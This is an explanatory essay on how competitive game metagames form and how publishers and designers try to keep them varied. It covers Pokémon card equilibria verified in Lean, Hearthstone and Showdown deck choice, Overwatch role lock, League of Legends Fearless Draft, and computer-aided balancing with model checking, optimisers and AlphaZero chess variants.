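Each win rate in the table is an estimate, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points for the match-up with the most data (2,845 matches) and about nine points for match-ups with around 100 matches. Ramos and Soria redrew all the win rates within their margins 10,000 times, solved for the equilibrium each time, and recovered the original set of decks in only 2.1% of the runs.

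Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and Raging Bolt each appeared in the equilibrium in more than 96% of the runs, but their shares varied widely. The 95% range was 1.8% to 32.6% for Raging Bolt and zero to 48.4% for Grimmsnarl. Dragapult appeared in the equilibrium in 22.1% of the runs.

Small errors in the match-up table could change which decks are in the equilibrium, because some only just miss it. Gardevoir Jellicent, for example, scores one percentage point less than the seven decks in the equilibrium, so an error of about half a point throughout the table could be enough to add it.

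Dragapult is four points short, so putting it in the equilibrium would take an error of about two points in every entry, each in the direction that helps it most. Ramos and Soria describe this margin as several times the sampling error, but by their own figures it is barely larger than the error in the best-measured match-up and much smaller than in the others. Since errors partly cancel out, the 10,000 runs are a better guide, and the results suggest that Dragapult probably doesn't belong in the equilibrium.

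### What machine checking establishes

Lean verified that, given the table, no deck can do better against the equilibrium mix than the decks already in it. It used exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. Lean also exposed 14 mistakes during the project, 11 of which were match-up percentages that Ramos and Soria had copied incorrectly. They noticed each copying error because a theorem that depended on the number failed, so an error that left every theorem true would have gone unnoticed.

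The proofs cannot show whether Trainer Hill, the website that supplied the results, recorded them accurately, whether three weeks of events represent the game well, or whether 50% is the right benchmark. Lean correctly confirmed that 46.7% is less than 50%, but the comparison with the average of the field is more informative. Ramos and Soria also proved that comparison, as part of the replicator calculation.

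Ramos and Soria's explanation of Dragapult's losses uses a valid proof but rests on a doubtful premise. Under the game's rules, Psychic-type Pokémon are weak to Dark-type attacks. They classify Dragapult as Psychic and prove that its losses to the three Dark decks, 13.1% of the field, are enough to pull its average below 50%. But SuperJump's *Dragapult Isn't a One-Trick Dragon* gives the card's Dragon type as the first reason for its strength. If the deck's main attacker is a Dragon type, the rule about Psychic Pokémon doesn't explain its losses. The losses are still in the data, since the win rates don't depend on how anyone classifies the cards.

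### A winning deck that was still overplayed

Hearthstone is an online card game in which players build 30-card decks. HSReplay's *Game Theory and Deck Choice* covers more than 4.8 million matches played in the Diamond and Legendary ranks between 20 April and 1 May 2020. It compares the equilibrium of a 15 by 15 match-up table with the decks players used.

Tempo Demon Hunter was the most-played deck in both ranks. It had the highest win rate in Diamond and the second highest in Legendary, behind Highlander Hunter. But players used Tempo Demon Hunter, Galakrond Secret Rogue and Highlander Mage much more often than they would at equilibrium. The most underplayed decks were Murloc Paladin, Egg Warrior and Token Druid. Tempo Demon Hunter won less than 40% of its matches against Egg Warrior, so it succeeded partly because few people played that deck.

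HSReplay recommends switching from overplayed decks to underplayed ones, on the grounds that underplayed decks should do especially well against the current field. The Pokémon data include a counterexample. Charizard Noctowl was underplayed, with 6.2% of play compared with an equilibrium share of 10.2%, but it won only 45.7% against the actual field, a point less than Dragapult. A player who wants to win this week needs the best response to this week's opponents, which may be quite different from the equilibrium mix.

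The result also depends on which decks the table includes. HSReplay first left out the roughly 30% of decks that didn't belong to the top 15 types, and the calculation made Egg Warrior the deck to play most often. Egg Warrior did very well against the other top decks, but it won less than half its matches against the excluded decks, the second-worst record against them. Adding the matches against these decks changed the recommendation.

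Ramos and Soria's table leaves out a similar 30.5% of the field. They calculate that Dragapult would need a 57.6% win rate against the missing decks to reach 50% overall. But they did not recalculate the equilibrium with those decks included, so the large shares of Grimmsnarl and Raging Bolt could have the same weakness as Egg Warrior's.

### Why players stay away from equilibrium

Hearthstone players need in-game currency to make cards, and many cannot afford every deck. If cost were the main thing keeping players from equilibrium, they should get much closer to it where everything is free. *Representation Learning for Behavioral Analysis of Complex Games* (Oblander, 2023) studies such a case, using 11.7 million matches from Pokémon Showdown, a fan-made site based on the Pokémon video games. Players there choose a team of six creatures before they know their opponent, and they can use any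 legal team immediately.

Oblander trained a neural network to estimate how any two teams would fare if their players were equally skilled. In equilibrium, every team in use would win 50% on average against the field. In practice, many teams were below 45%, though very few were above 55%. The spread of win rates did not shrink in the months between rule changes. Players who changed their team improved it only 50.75% of the time, and the average gain in win rate was 0.04 percentage points.

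Players mostly moved toward what was popular. The network represents each team as a point, with strategically similar teams close together, so Oblander could estimate what moved players toward or away from particular teams. The average team in use the day before had a weight of 55.8%. The best response to the previous day's teams had a weight of −0.68%, so players moved very slightly away from it once the model accounted for other influences. The 55.8% figure may overstate copying, since players who follow the same news could make similar changes independently. The model left about 80% of the variation in new teams unexplained.

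Copying popular teams is a reasonable shortcut, since among players of similar skill, those with more typical teams tended to win more. Working out a best response is much harder, because a player would have to average over hundreds of thousands of possible opposing teams whose frequencies nobody knows exactly.

Personal experience is a poor substitute for that calculation. A Pokémon card player comparing a deck that wins 52.7% of the time with one that wins 46.7% would need to play more than 500 matches with each before the six-point difference exceeded the usual 95% margin of error, and by then the field would have changed. Players on Showdown also read too much into their own results. They were more than twice as likely to change teams after a run of losses as after a run of wins, and they barely allowed for luck or the strength of their opponents.

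Imitation can lead to equilibrium when players can easily see what wins. Mohlin, Östling and Wang studied a lottery-like game won by whoever picks the lowest number that nobody else has chosen. Players quickly came close to the equilibrium, and the best explanation was that they chose numbers similar to previous winning ones. They learned the winning number after every round, and the rules stayed the same. In a card game, players can often see which decks are common more easily than which ones win, and new cards keep changing which decks are good.

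Past results had a limited influence on which decks Hearthstone players chose. Zuparic, Khuu and Zach (2020), in *Information theory and player deck choice in online Collectable Card Games*, examined three years of deck shares and win rates. They modelled players who favour decks that were common, or that had beaten their own deck, in the previous reporting period. The model accounted for about 20% of the uncertainty in deck choice, measured by Shannon entropy, and for much less just after a large set of new cards was released. The data didn't follow individual players, so the 20% depends on the behaviour the model assumes.

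Some changes did spread through the field much as one would expect from the match-up table. In July 2017, the publisher weakened a card central to the Crystal Rogue deck, and the deck then disappeared. Token Druid had done well against Crystal Rogue and eventually disappeared too. Jade Druid, which had done badly against Crystal Rogue, became even more popular.

In Hearthstone, the variety of decks usually rose after an expansion as people experimented, then fell as they found the strongest decks. On Showdown, the variety of teams instead tended to drop after a rule change and then gradually rise. Oblander attributes part of the drop to skilled players, who use a narrower range of teams and play the most just after a change.

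Players also choose decks for reasons that a payoff table leaves out. Zuparic and colleagues mention Marin the Fox, a risky Hearthstone card that people put in their decks because its rewards were satisfying to play. Ramos and Soria suggest that tournament players may prefer decks with even match-ups, because two or three losses can eliminate them. But if each opponent is drawn at random from the field, the chance of winning a round is the deck's average win rate, however uneven its match-ups are. Dragapult's match-ups are also far from even, with win rates ranging from 34% to 64% against common opponents.

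Finally, some of the apparent mistakes may come from how researchers group decks. Dragapult Charizard, a separate entry in Ramos and Soria's table, won 48.7% of its matches, two percentage points more than Dragapult Dusknoir. That was above the field's average, so under the replicator model its share grows while Dragapult Dusknoir's shrinks. Each entry also covers many card lists and players of very different ability. A player with a well-tuned list and years of practice may be right to keep playing a deck that does poorly on average.

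## Overwatch and League of Legends: two rules meant to force variety

When a publisher bans a card, players can look for the next strongest deck. The publishers of two team video games instead changed the rules for putting a team together. In July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment required every Overwatch team to have two players in each of three roles. In 2025, Riot Games stopped professional League of Legends teams from reusing characters within a series of games. The Overwatch rule ended the prevailing line-up at once, but a new one replaced it in about three weeks. The League of Legends rule is still in force, and its clearest effect is that teams use their familiar characters more evenly.

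### From dive to GOATS

In Overwatch, two teams of six fight to hold territory or escort a vehicle. Each player controls a character called a hero and can switch heroes during the match. Tanks absorb damage, supports heal their team-mates, and damage heroes do most of the killing. Both teams can use the same heroes, so a team can copy its opponent exactly.

The 27 heroes available in early 2018 allowed about 300,000 different teams. According to The Ringer, professionals chose one type of team, called dive, about 80% of the time on the maps that suited it. Dive teams used fast heroes to jump together on isolated opponents. Dive had spread as a counter-strategy to slow teams with three tanks. In 2017 Blizzard weakened several tanks, and after that the best counter to a dive team was another dive team.

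Dive's advantage in any one fight was small. In March 2018, dive teams won 54.3% of their fights against other types of team on the maps that suited dive. But a match contains dozens of fights. If a match consisted of 60 independent fights and went to the team that won more of them, a team with a 54.3% chance of winning each fight would have about a 75% chance of winning the match. Geoff Goodman, the game's principal designer, summed up the teams' reasoning as "why would we play a 5 percent worse composition?"

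In March 2018 Blizzard released Brigitte, a durable support hero who could stun divers or knock them back. According to Engadget's *Overwatch League's latest big change is great for viewers*, a lower-tier team called GOATS then combined Brigitte with two other supports and three tanks, and used no damage heroes. Stronger teams copied the line-up, which became known as GOATS. By 2019 it was the standard in the Overwatch League, the top professional competition. Both sides in a match often had nearly the same six heroes: Reinhardt or Winston, Zarya, D.Va, Lúcio, Brigitte, and either Moira or Zenyatta.

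Teams copied GOATS partly because its heroes could counter one another's strongest attacks. D.Va could erase Zarya's, a gravity trap, and Brigitte could interrupt Reinhardt's. The three supports also healed so fast that opponents struggled to kill anyone. A team with a different line-up gave up some of these defences and still had to overcome the healing. Copying GOATS gave a team only an even chance against an equally skilled GOATS team, but other line-ups usually lost.

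### Balance patches and the Shanghai Dragons

Blizzard first tried to weaken GOATS by adjusting the heroes. A patch (an update to the game) changed nearly two-thirds of them between the first and second of the 2019 season's four stages. *Statistics show growing shift in Overwatch League meta after patch* (Bhatti, 2019) compared pick rates in stage one with those in the first week of stage two. Lúcio's rate fell from 94.1% to 62.4%, and the average for the five most-used heroes fell from 87.8% to 57.1%. If these rates are shares of playing time, the top five filled about 4.4 of a team's six places before the patch and 2.9 after it, while all the other heroes together went from 1.6 places to 3.1.

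One week is a short test, and teams often experiment just after a patch. Tanks and supports were still the most-used heroes, and GOATS remained common. The patch seems to have made GOATS less reliable without making any one alternative clearly better.

Some teams found ways to beat GOATS under the existing rules. Several used Sombra, a hero who can briefly disable opponents' abilities, and the Chengdu Hunters built a line-up around a tank called Wrecking Ball. The Shanghai Dragons, who had lost all 40 of their matches in 2018, filled their team with damage heroes and beat the league's three strongest teams in a row to win the stage-three playoffs.

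Three matches are too few to show how well Shanghai's line-up would have done against GOATS in general, and its opponents had little practice against it. Still, the result is good evidence that GOATS was a prevailing strategy, not a dominant one. Blizzard changed the rules before the next stage, so it is unknown whether other teams would have adopted the counter-strategy.

### Two players per role

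From stage four, which began at the end of July 2019, every team had to field two tanks, two damage heroes and two supports. Players had to stay in one role for a whole map, though they could still switch heroes within that role. Jeff Kaplan, the game's director, said Blizzard did not intend the rule to target any one strategy. The company had worked on it for more than a year, and the rule also applied to ordinary players, who often ended up on teams with too many damage heroes.

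The rule made GOATS illegal, along with most other line-ups. With the 30 heroes then in the game (7 tanks, 7 supports and 16 damage heroes), teams could previously choose from 593,775 combinations. The rule left 52,920, or about 9%. It also banned teams with three or more damage heroes, which removed one possible counter to GOATS.

Even so, teams used a wider variety of heroes. They played all 30 in the first week, though that count doesn't show how evenly they used them. PC Gamer's *Forced role lock is the dramatic change Overwatch League needed* reported that dive and snipers had returned, and that teams used Mei, previously a rare choice, about 40% of the time.

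By the third week a new standard lineup had formed, which Kotaku Australia described as Orisa, Roadhog, Mei, Reaper, Lúcio and Moira. Orisa protected the team with a shield and pulled opponents out of position, which let Roadhog drag them in with a hook. Reaper killed tanks at close range, and Mei froze whole groups of opponents. Some viewers soon complained in the broadcast chat that it looked like GOATS again, since teams still bunched together, moved forward and used their strongest abilities in a fixed order.

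Engadget was more positive at the end of the stage, finding that only Orisa and Mei appeared in nearly every line-up and that damage players were again switching heroes to counter one another. The new standard was therefore probably looser than GOATS. Kotaku Australia also noted that line-ups still varied by map and that more damage heroes were starting to appear.

Line-ups varied in the first week largely because nobody knew which was best under the new rule, so teams tried many. As results came in, every team had the same reason as before to adopt whatever won most often. The limit on roles removed GOATS, but it did not ensure that the strongest remaining line-ups would beat one another in a cycle. It is unclear how long the Orisa line-up would have lasted, because Blizzard added a new tank, Sigma, for the playoffs. Engadget expected teams to pair Sigma with Orisa for a second shield.

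The rule also changed which teams won. The Washington Justice had won 2 matches and lost 19 in the first three stages, when their star damage player had to play a tank. They went 6–1 in stage four and beat the Vancouver Titans, one of the league's two best teams, 4–0. Shanghai went 1–6 in the same stage. Some fans disliked results that seemed unconnected to the rest of the season, and Kotaku Australia pointed out that frequent rule changes leave players little time to find counter-strategies like Shanghai's. Goodman had raised the same difficulty in 2018, saying he preferred to let players find a counter-strategy but could not always tell how long to wait.

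### How Fearless Draft works

In League of Legends, two teams of five players each control characters called champions. Each player usually takes one of five positions: top lane, jungle, mid lane, or one of two in the bottom lane. Before each game, each team bans five champions and picks five in a draft. A champion that one team picks or bans is unavailable to the other, so the two teams can't use the same line-up against each other, as Overwatch teams do. Before 2025, however, a team could use the same champions in every game of a series.

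Under Fearless Draft, neither team can pick a champion that either team has already played in the series. Bans last for only one game. Each game uses up ten champions, so 40 are unavailable by the fifth game of a best-of-five series, and that game's ten bans raise the total to 50 of the roughly 170 in League of Legends. Teams that play all five games must use 50 different champions between them, whereas under the old rules they could have used the same ten throughout.

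According to RFT.GG, China's development league first introduced the format in 2022 to make young players learn more champions. China's top league adopted it in 2024. Riot tried it in every major region at the start of 2025, then announced on its competition site, LoL Esports, that the format would stay for the rest of the season. It doesn't apply to single-game matches.

Role lock restricts which heroes a team can combine, whereas Fearless Draft limits how often the same champion can be played in a series. Even if teams rank the champions as they did before, their favourites will appear less often, because teams have to pick lower-ranked champions after the first game.

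### The same champions, used more evenly

The number of champions in use changed little in the regional leagues. Cohen reports in *Fear No More* that in both 2024 and 2025, one new champion appeared for every 3.8 games in the Korean league (the LCK) and for every 2.3 games in the European league (the LEC). These ratios depend on the length of the season, because most champions first appear early on, and Cohen doesn't give the total number of games. Sheep Esports avoids this problem by comparing the LEC's winter playoffs, which had the same format in both years. Teams used 59 champions in 40 games in 2024 and 59 in 39 games in 2025.

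The most popular champions did appear less often. Azir fell from 23 picks in the 2024 playoffs (58% of games) to 13 in 2025 (33%). Cohen reports that the most-picked champion at the World Championship had 48 picks in 2024 and 27 in 2025.

Corrected totals put the leading champion in 51% of all World Championship games in 2024 and 35% in 2025. GameRiv gives the 2024 leader, Rell, 54 picks over the whole event, so Cohen's 48 probably leaves out the opening play-in stage. bo3.gg equates 79 games with 96.3% of the 2024 tournament, which implies 82 games after the play-ins, and esports.gg's *Get used to this* counts 24 play-in games, for a total of 106. Without the play-ins, Rell's share would be about 59%. The figure of 27 picks for 2025 seems to leave out the final. Xin Zhao had 27 picks before it, according to Xu in *Worlds 2025 Trivia*, and *LoL Worlds 2025 By The Numbers* (2025) gives a final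 total of 28 in 80 games.

In the published pick counts, the 20 most-picked champions at the World Championship accounted for 58% of all picks in 2024 and about 50% in 2025.

| | 2024, old rules | 2025, Fearless Draft |
|---|---|---|
| LCK, games per new champion | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| LEC, games per new champion | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| LEC winter playoffs, champions used | 59 in 40 games | 59 in 39 games |
| LEC winter playoffs, games with Azir | 58% | 33% |
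| World Championship, champions used | 90 | 102 |
| World Championship, games with the most-picked champion | 51% | 35% |
| World Championship, share of picks going to the top 20 | 58% | 50% |

Champion use can become more even while the number of champions stays the same. Suppose teams use ten champions in one position. Two favourites have 35% of the picks each, and the other eight share the remaining 30% equally, so the effective number of champions is 5.6. If a new rule cuts the favourites to 20% each and the other eight share the rest equally, the effective number rises to 9.0, although teams still use only ten champions. A team that can't have its first choice usually takes its second or third, which other teams were already playing. Molecule, a professional analyst whom Cohen interviewed, called this "spreading out the same pool".

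The World Championship is the exception, with twelve more champions used in 2025 than in 2024. At least three of the champions used in 2025 (Yunara, Mel and Ambessa) were new to the event. Such counts also depend heavily on rare picks. Esports.gg found that 22 champions were each picked only once in the 2025 Swiss stage, the round before the knockouts. Those 22 made up 29% of the champions used but only 4% of the picks.

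### Favourites once per series

The favourites were picked less often largely because the rule allows a champion to appear at most once per series. Azir was picked 13 times in a 2025 playoff with 14 series, so he still appeared in nearly every series. The old rules had allowed teams to pick him again in the same series. The main part of the 2025 World Championship had 20 single games and 20 longer series, so no champion could be picked more than 40 times. Xin Zhao was picked 28 times, or 70% of the maximum.

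Teams can also ban the same champion in every game of a series, so a champion can affect every draft without being played. At the same tournament Yunara had 15 picks and 56 bans, so teams picked or banned her in 89% of games. For Aurora, the most contested champion of 2024, the figure was 96%. On this measure the change is much smaller than the change in pick counts.

Riot's balance patches also push teams away from popular champions, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of Fearless Draft. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) describes the criteria Riot has published for its two main international events. Riot weakens a champion if teams pick or ban it in 90% of games on one patch, or 80% on two patches in a row. For the 2020 World Championship, it also aimed for each position to have at least ten champions that teams picked or banned in at least 5% of games.

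Kwak examined the patches before the ten World Championships from 2016 to 2025. Riot weakened 52% of the most contested tenth of champions and strengthened 1%. It weakened 6% of the least contested four-fifths and strengthened 23%. Teams then picked or banned the weakened champions an average of 12.6 percentage points less often at the World Championship than in the preceding regional games. This policy works somewhat like a counter-strategy, since a champion becomes a worse choice once too many teams want it.

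Riot's patches affected some teams more than others. On average, a third of a team's earlier picks were champions that Riot weakened in patches the team had not yet played, and the typical gap between the most and least affected teams in a year was 23 percentage points. Kwak measured each team's range by the effective number of champions it played in each position. Teams with a wider range were not detectably less affected once Kwak accounted for how popular the champions were. It is unclear whether the patches changed who won, because ten tournaments provide too little data to detect a modest effect.

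### Objections from coaches and analysts

Fans like Fearless Draft. In a poll that accompanied Cohen's article, 87.6% of 581 respondents said they enjoyed it, and 90% of 14,000 respondents to an earlier Sheep Esports poll wanted it to continue. The respondents chose to take part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but opponents would have to be far less likely to respond than supporters for most fans to oppose the format. Zeph, an assistant coach at the French team Karmine Corp, considers its popularity the main argument for keeping it, because players' careers depend on having an audience.

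The people Cohen interviewed had several complaints. Trayton, a French commentator, thinks the first two games of a series now look even more alike than before. Teams begin with the strongest champions and the combinations they have practised, and have to improvise only from the third game on. But he also thinks the later games have become far more interesting, as teams work out what they can build from the champions that are left.

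Those later games can also be lopsided. Trayton says a team sometimes loses the fifth game in the draft because the remaining champions suit its opponents much better. Defenders of the format regard this as a test of skill, since teams can plan for it and choose players whose champions complement one another. But a bad draft matters more in the deciding game than in the opening game, because a team that loses the opener still has time to recover.

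Molecule regrets the loss of specialists. Some players used to shape a whole tournament with a champion few others could play well, and opponents had to find an answer or keep banning it. Now an unusual pick, such as Anivia played by the European mid-laner Caps, appears once and is gone for the rest of the series. Seeel, the head coach of the Brazilian team Vivo Keyd Stars, says that knowing many champions used to be a bonus and is now a requirement. The result may be more variety within each series but less difference between players.

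Teams also continue to copy one another. At the 2025 Mid-Season Invitational, an international tournament, the European team G2 let its opponents have Azir and Xin Zhao, two of the strongest champions, so it could pick Varus, Maokai and Yone together, and it won. The next day, Gen.G, one of Korea's best teams, went straight for the same three champions in a practice match against Movistar KOI, which Zeph was then coaching. Fearless Draft prevents a team from repeating such a combination later in the series, but any other team can start its next series with the same one.

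A stricter version, which players call Iron Man, would also make bans last for the whole series. A fifth game would then begin with 80 champions unavailable, before its own ten bans. Molecule and Seeel both reject Iron Man as a standard format. Molecule expects teams would quickly run out of suitable champions for the two bottom-lane positions.

### The 2026 season

Riot kept Fearless Draft for 2026, as Sheep Esports reported at the end of the previous season. It also added a rule called First Selection, which lets a team choose either its side of the map or whether to pick first or second, according to Hotspawn's *League of Legends Esports to introduce First Selection in 2026*. Pick order matters more late in a series, when fewer good champions remain, so the choice could make some drafts less lopsided.

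Molecule thinks the format is working better in its second year. Many teams prepared poorly in 2025 because they expected Riot to drop the format, while other changes to the game disrupted play. Riot now makes most of its changes to professional play around international events, which gives teams longer to prepare with a stable set of champions.

At the 2026 World Championship, teams again picked more than 100 champions. The Japanese review *恒例の“皇帝”は不在も、Worlds 2026は「チームが力を発揮できる、柔軟性のあるメタだった」* (飯田, 2026) reports an assessment by Matthew Leung-Harrison, Riot's lead gameplay designer. Nobody picked Azir, a fixture of earlier tournaments, but teams picked or banned Nocturne and Vi in nearly every game, even after Riot had adjusted both. Leung-Harrison had hoped for more variety, and noted that experimenting becomes riskier as teams advance.

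The bottom lane was the least varied part of the tournament. Riot had stopped ranged champions from taking over the support position, but teams then settled on a few fixed pairs of champions. Even so, the winners, Bilibili Gaming, had Viper play mages in the bottom lane instead of the usual marksmen at the end of the tournament.

Top-lane players had the widest range in 2026. GameK's *Đây chính là vị trí phản ánh rõ nhất ảnh hưởng của* (2026) reports that only two of the ten players who used the most champions in the major leagues were marksmen. The top-laner Zeus led the list with 32 champions, but he won 50.9% of his games, his first year below 60%. We can't tell from one player's record whether using more champions lowered his win rate, because team-mates and opponents also affect it. GameK expects Fearless Draft to remain a strong influence in 2027.

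## RPGLite and new rules for chess: finding a dominant strategy before people do

Wizards, Blizzard and Riot all stepped in after players had settled on a deck or line-up. Designers would rather find a dominant strategy before release. They usually want many viable options, with a counter to every strong move, a second counter that beats the first, and a third that beats the second. They rarely have to add a fourth, because the original move usually beats the third. Human testers can look for missing counters, but they are slow and may overlook what millions of players later find, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

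### Taking an option away

Jaffe (2013) argued in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* that counting how often programs use each move in a game is a misleading way to judge how much that move matters. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, but a player who could never move the king would be in serious trouble.

Jaffe's alternative, restricted play, limits what one player can do and measures how often that player still wins against an opponent who knows the restriction and exploits it. The restriction might be a forbidden card or a ban on planning more than one move ahead.

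Jaffe's lab used this method on Monsters Divided, a card game that teaches fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has a red, a green and a blue monster, plus power cards that change a monster's fraction. The game is small enough for a program to calculate optimal play. In a version with a power card that adds 1/2, green was too weak. A player who never used it still won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.4% for a player who never used blue and 7.8% for one who never used red. Changing the card to add 2/3 made blue too strong. The designers worked through about twenty versions this way before they had one worth testing on people.

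Restricted play only answers questions that the designer thinks to ask. An unexpected combination of moves could still slip through.

### A chain of best responses

In *Using Probabilistic Model Checking to Balance Games*, Kavanagh (2021) used a computer to search all the strategies of a small game called RPGLite. Each player picks a team of two characters, and the teams take turns attacking. Every attack hits with a fixed probability, and a team loses when both its characters run out of health. The first version had three characters and so three possible teams. The Knight hits hard, the Archer attacks both opponents at once, and the Wizard's hits stop a character from acting on its next turn.

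A model checker is a program that works through every position a system can reach and calculates exact probabilities. For this version of RPGLite, the largest model had 816,480 positions. Given a complete strategy for one player, the model checker can find the opponent's best response and calculate how often it wins. Kavanagh's method, Chained Strategy Generation, repeats this calculation:

1. Start with a random strategy for one of the teams.
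2. For each team, calculate the highest possible chance of beating the current strategy.
3. Take the team with the highest chance, and make its best response the new current strategy.
4. Repeat until a strategy appears that has appeared before.

The chain must eventually repeat a strategy, because the game has a finite number of strategies and the model checker always returns the same best response to a given strategy. If the chain reaches a strategy that is the best response to itself, it stays there. Otherwise it cycles, as it would in rock–paper–scissors. Unlike in fictitious play, each new strategy is a response only to the one before it.

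Kavanagh calls a strategy "dominant" if it is the best response to itself. This is weaker than strict dominance, because another strategy may still do better against weak opponents. No opponent can beat the strategy more than half the time, so "unbeatable" is a more accurate word. If both players use an unbeatable strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

Kavanagh ran the chain six times on each of five versions:

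| Version | Values | Team with an unbeatable strategy | Where the chain ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting values | Knight–Archer | At that strategy |
| B | A, with the Wizard's accuracy raised from 75% to 85% | None | Cycle of 4 strategies |
| C | B, with the Archer's health cut from 7 to 6 | None | Cycle of 8 |
| D | B, with the Knight's health raised from 8 to 9 | None | Cycle of 6 |
| E | A different set of values | Knight–Wizard | Cycle of 3 or 16 |

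In version A, no other team could win more than 48.3% of games against the best Knight–Archer strategy. Making the Wizard slightly more accurate fixed this. In version B, Knight–Archer beat Archer–Wizard, Archer–Wizard beat Knight–Wizard, and Knight–Wizard beat Knight–Archer.

Knight–Wizard had an unbeatable strategy in version E, but none of the method's six runs found it. Each step picks the strategy that beats the current one by the most, and an unbeatable strategy may beat its opponents by only a little. Kavanagh therefore tested for unbeatable strategies separately. Any such strategy must also be optimal against an opponent with the same team, so a game with three teams has only three candidates to check.

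### What RPGLite's players did

Kavanagh and a colleague released RPGLite as a mobile app with eight characters, which allow 28 teams. For this version, Kavanagh calculated how often each team would beat every other with perfect play. Kavanagh required that no team have an unbeatable strategy, and that every character belong to at least one team that was the best answer to some other team. Checking one set of values took about 20 minutes.

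Players completed 3,413 games with the first set of values and 4,118 with a second set, which Kavanagh introduced after 27 days. Hundreds of people took part, many recruited through university emails. Most played few games, and only 66 played more than ten with the second set.

The first set of values barely met the conditions, and Kavanagh chose it partly for that reason. With perfect play, Rogue–Monk had the advantage over every other team except Wizard–Rogue, which beat it 50.54% of the time. A Monk who hits can act again immediately, so it can weaken an opponent until the Rogue can eliminate them. Together they have a 38% chance of eliminating a character with 8 health in a single turn. Wizard–Rogue counters by stunning the Monk and then eliminating it.

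Players discovered Rogue–Monk, which was the most popular team by the end of the season, but Wizard–Rogue did not become more popular in response. Even with perfect players, it would take about 33,000 games between these two teams to distinguish a 50.54% win rate from 50% at the 95% confidence level.

Players also chose their teams without seeing the opponent's, so a team's average result mattered more than any one match-up. With perfect play, Rogue–Monk averaged 59.8% against all teams and Wizard–Rogue averaged 53.1%. These averages don't fully explain what people chose, because Wizard–Monk had a slightly higher average than Rogue–Monk but was much less popular.

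Players never all settled on Rogue–Monk. Only 89 games, or 2.6% of the total, had it on both sides. If opponents met at random, it made up about 16% of all team choices over the season.

In the first season, the characters' calculated average results under perfect play put them in nearly the same order as their actual win rates, with only the Healer out of place. In the second season, the calculations overrated the Healer and the Knight and badly underrated the Barbarian.

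The second set of values also met both conditions, and no team was as close to unbeatable as Rogue–Monk had been. Yet the Gunner appeared on 49% of teams, compared with the 25% expected if all characters were used equally. An early sign of this was that the two teams closest to unbeatable both included the Gunner. Kavanagh's conditions rule out an unbeatable team, but they don't prevent one character from being used far more than the others.

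A team's popularity was harder to predict than its strength. Kavanagh tried to forecast how often players would use each team in the next 200 games. One method assumed, as the chain does, that everyone would switch to the best response to what people had just been playing. Its typical error was 24 uses per team in the first season and 35 in the second, although the average team had only 14 uses. Assuming that usage would stay the same gave an error of about 10 in both seasons. Oblander found something similar on Pokémon Showdown, where players followed popular teams rather than best responses.

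With so few regular players, one person could also distort the figures. Archer–Rogue lost most of its games in the second season but was still among the more popular teams, because one player accounted for 789 of its 1,145 uses.

### Drawing the wanted pattern of wins

Kavanagh's conditions exclude certain bad outcomes. In a method called metagame autobalancing, the designer instead specifies the outcome they want. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, have the designer draw a graph with a point for each strategy and an arrow for each win, weighted by the size of the win. A program then chooses values for the game, has computer players fight out every match-up, and compares the resulting graph with the target. If gᵢⱼ is the weight of strategy i's win over j in the current game and tᵢⱼ is the weight the designer wants, the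 distance to minimise is

Σ (gᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ)² / n

where the sum covers all pairs of strategies and n is a constant that turns it into an average. An optimiser uses the distances measured so far to decide which values to try next.

Suppose the designer wants ordinary rock–paper–scissors, with every win worth 1. The program can set three payoffs between −1 and 1: rock's against paper, rock's against scissors, and paper's against scissors. Its first attempt might be −1, 1 and 0. Rock then loses to paper and beats scissors, as it should, but paper and scissors tie. The only missing arrow is scissors' win over paper, so the squared differences add up to 1. Changing the last payoff to −1 brings the distance to zero. But the optimiser doesn't have information about which payoff is wrong, and it needed up to 180 attempts to get within 1% of the right values.

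Hernandez and colleagues then tried a more realistic game, Workshop Warfare, in which each player picks one of three robots. They set two targets: a cycle in which each robot beats the next 70% of the time, and even odds in every match-up.

| Match-up | Cyclic target | Result | Even target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 70% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Nail against Saw | 70% | 64% | 50% | 36% |
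| Torch against Nail | 70% | 69% | 50% | 52% |

The cyclic version came out well. At these win rates, its equilibrium uses each robot between 27% and 37% of the time, and the effective number of strategies is 2.98 out of a possible 3. In the even version, two of the three match-ups are close to the target, but Saw does better than Nail against every robot, so nobody should ever pick Nail. When all match-ups are meant to be even, a small error can make one choice dominate another, whereas a cycle of 70% wins can be off by several points without this happening.

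Each of these win rates comes from only 50 games, so the margin of error is about 14 points. Nail's weakness may partly be bad luck. Playing more games would have taken a lot of computing time, since each of the two searches already took about 96 hours.

The optimiser can also meet a target in ways the designer would not like. In the even version, one or two hits destroyed any robot, and Saw's special ability was almost permanent.

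### Nine changes to the rules of chess

No computer can work through every position in chess, but a very strong program can stand in for perfect players. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. They trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, then had it play 10,000 games of each variant at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik helped assess the play.

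The table gives White's average score, counting a draw as half a win. Its last column compares the variety of openings with that of ordinary chess. To measure this variety, Tomašev and colleagues calculated the entropy of the first 20 turns (ten by each side) from the probabilities that AlphaZero's network assigns to moves before any search. The exponential of that entropy is the effective number of openings.

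| Variant | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Opening variety (ordinary chess = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 50.8% | 1 |
| No-castling | No castling at all | 53.3% | 51.3% | 0.4 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 0.5 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move one or two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 0.5 |
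| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 0.5 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% | 1.5 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 21 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can step backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% | 41 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 270 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% | 32,000 |

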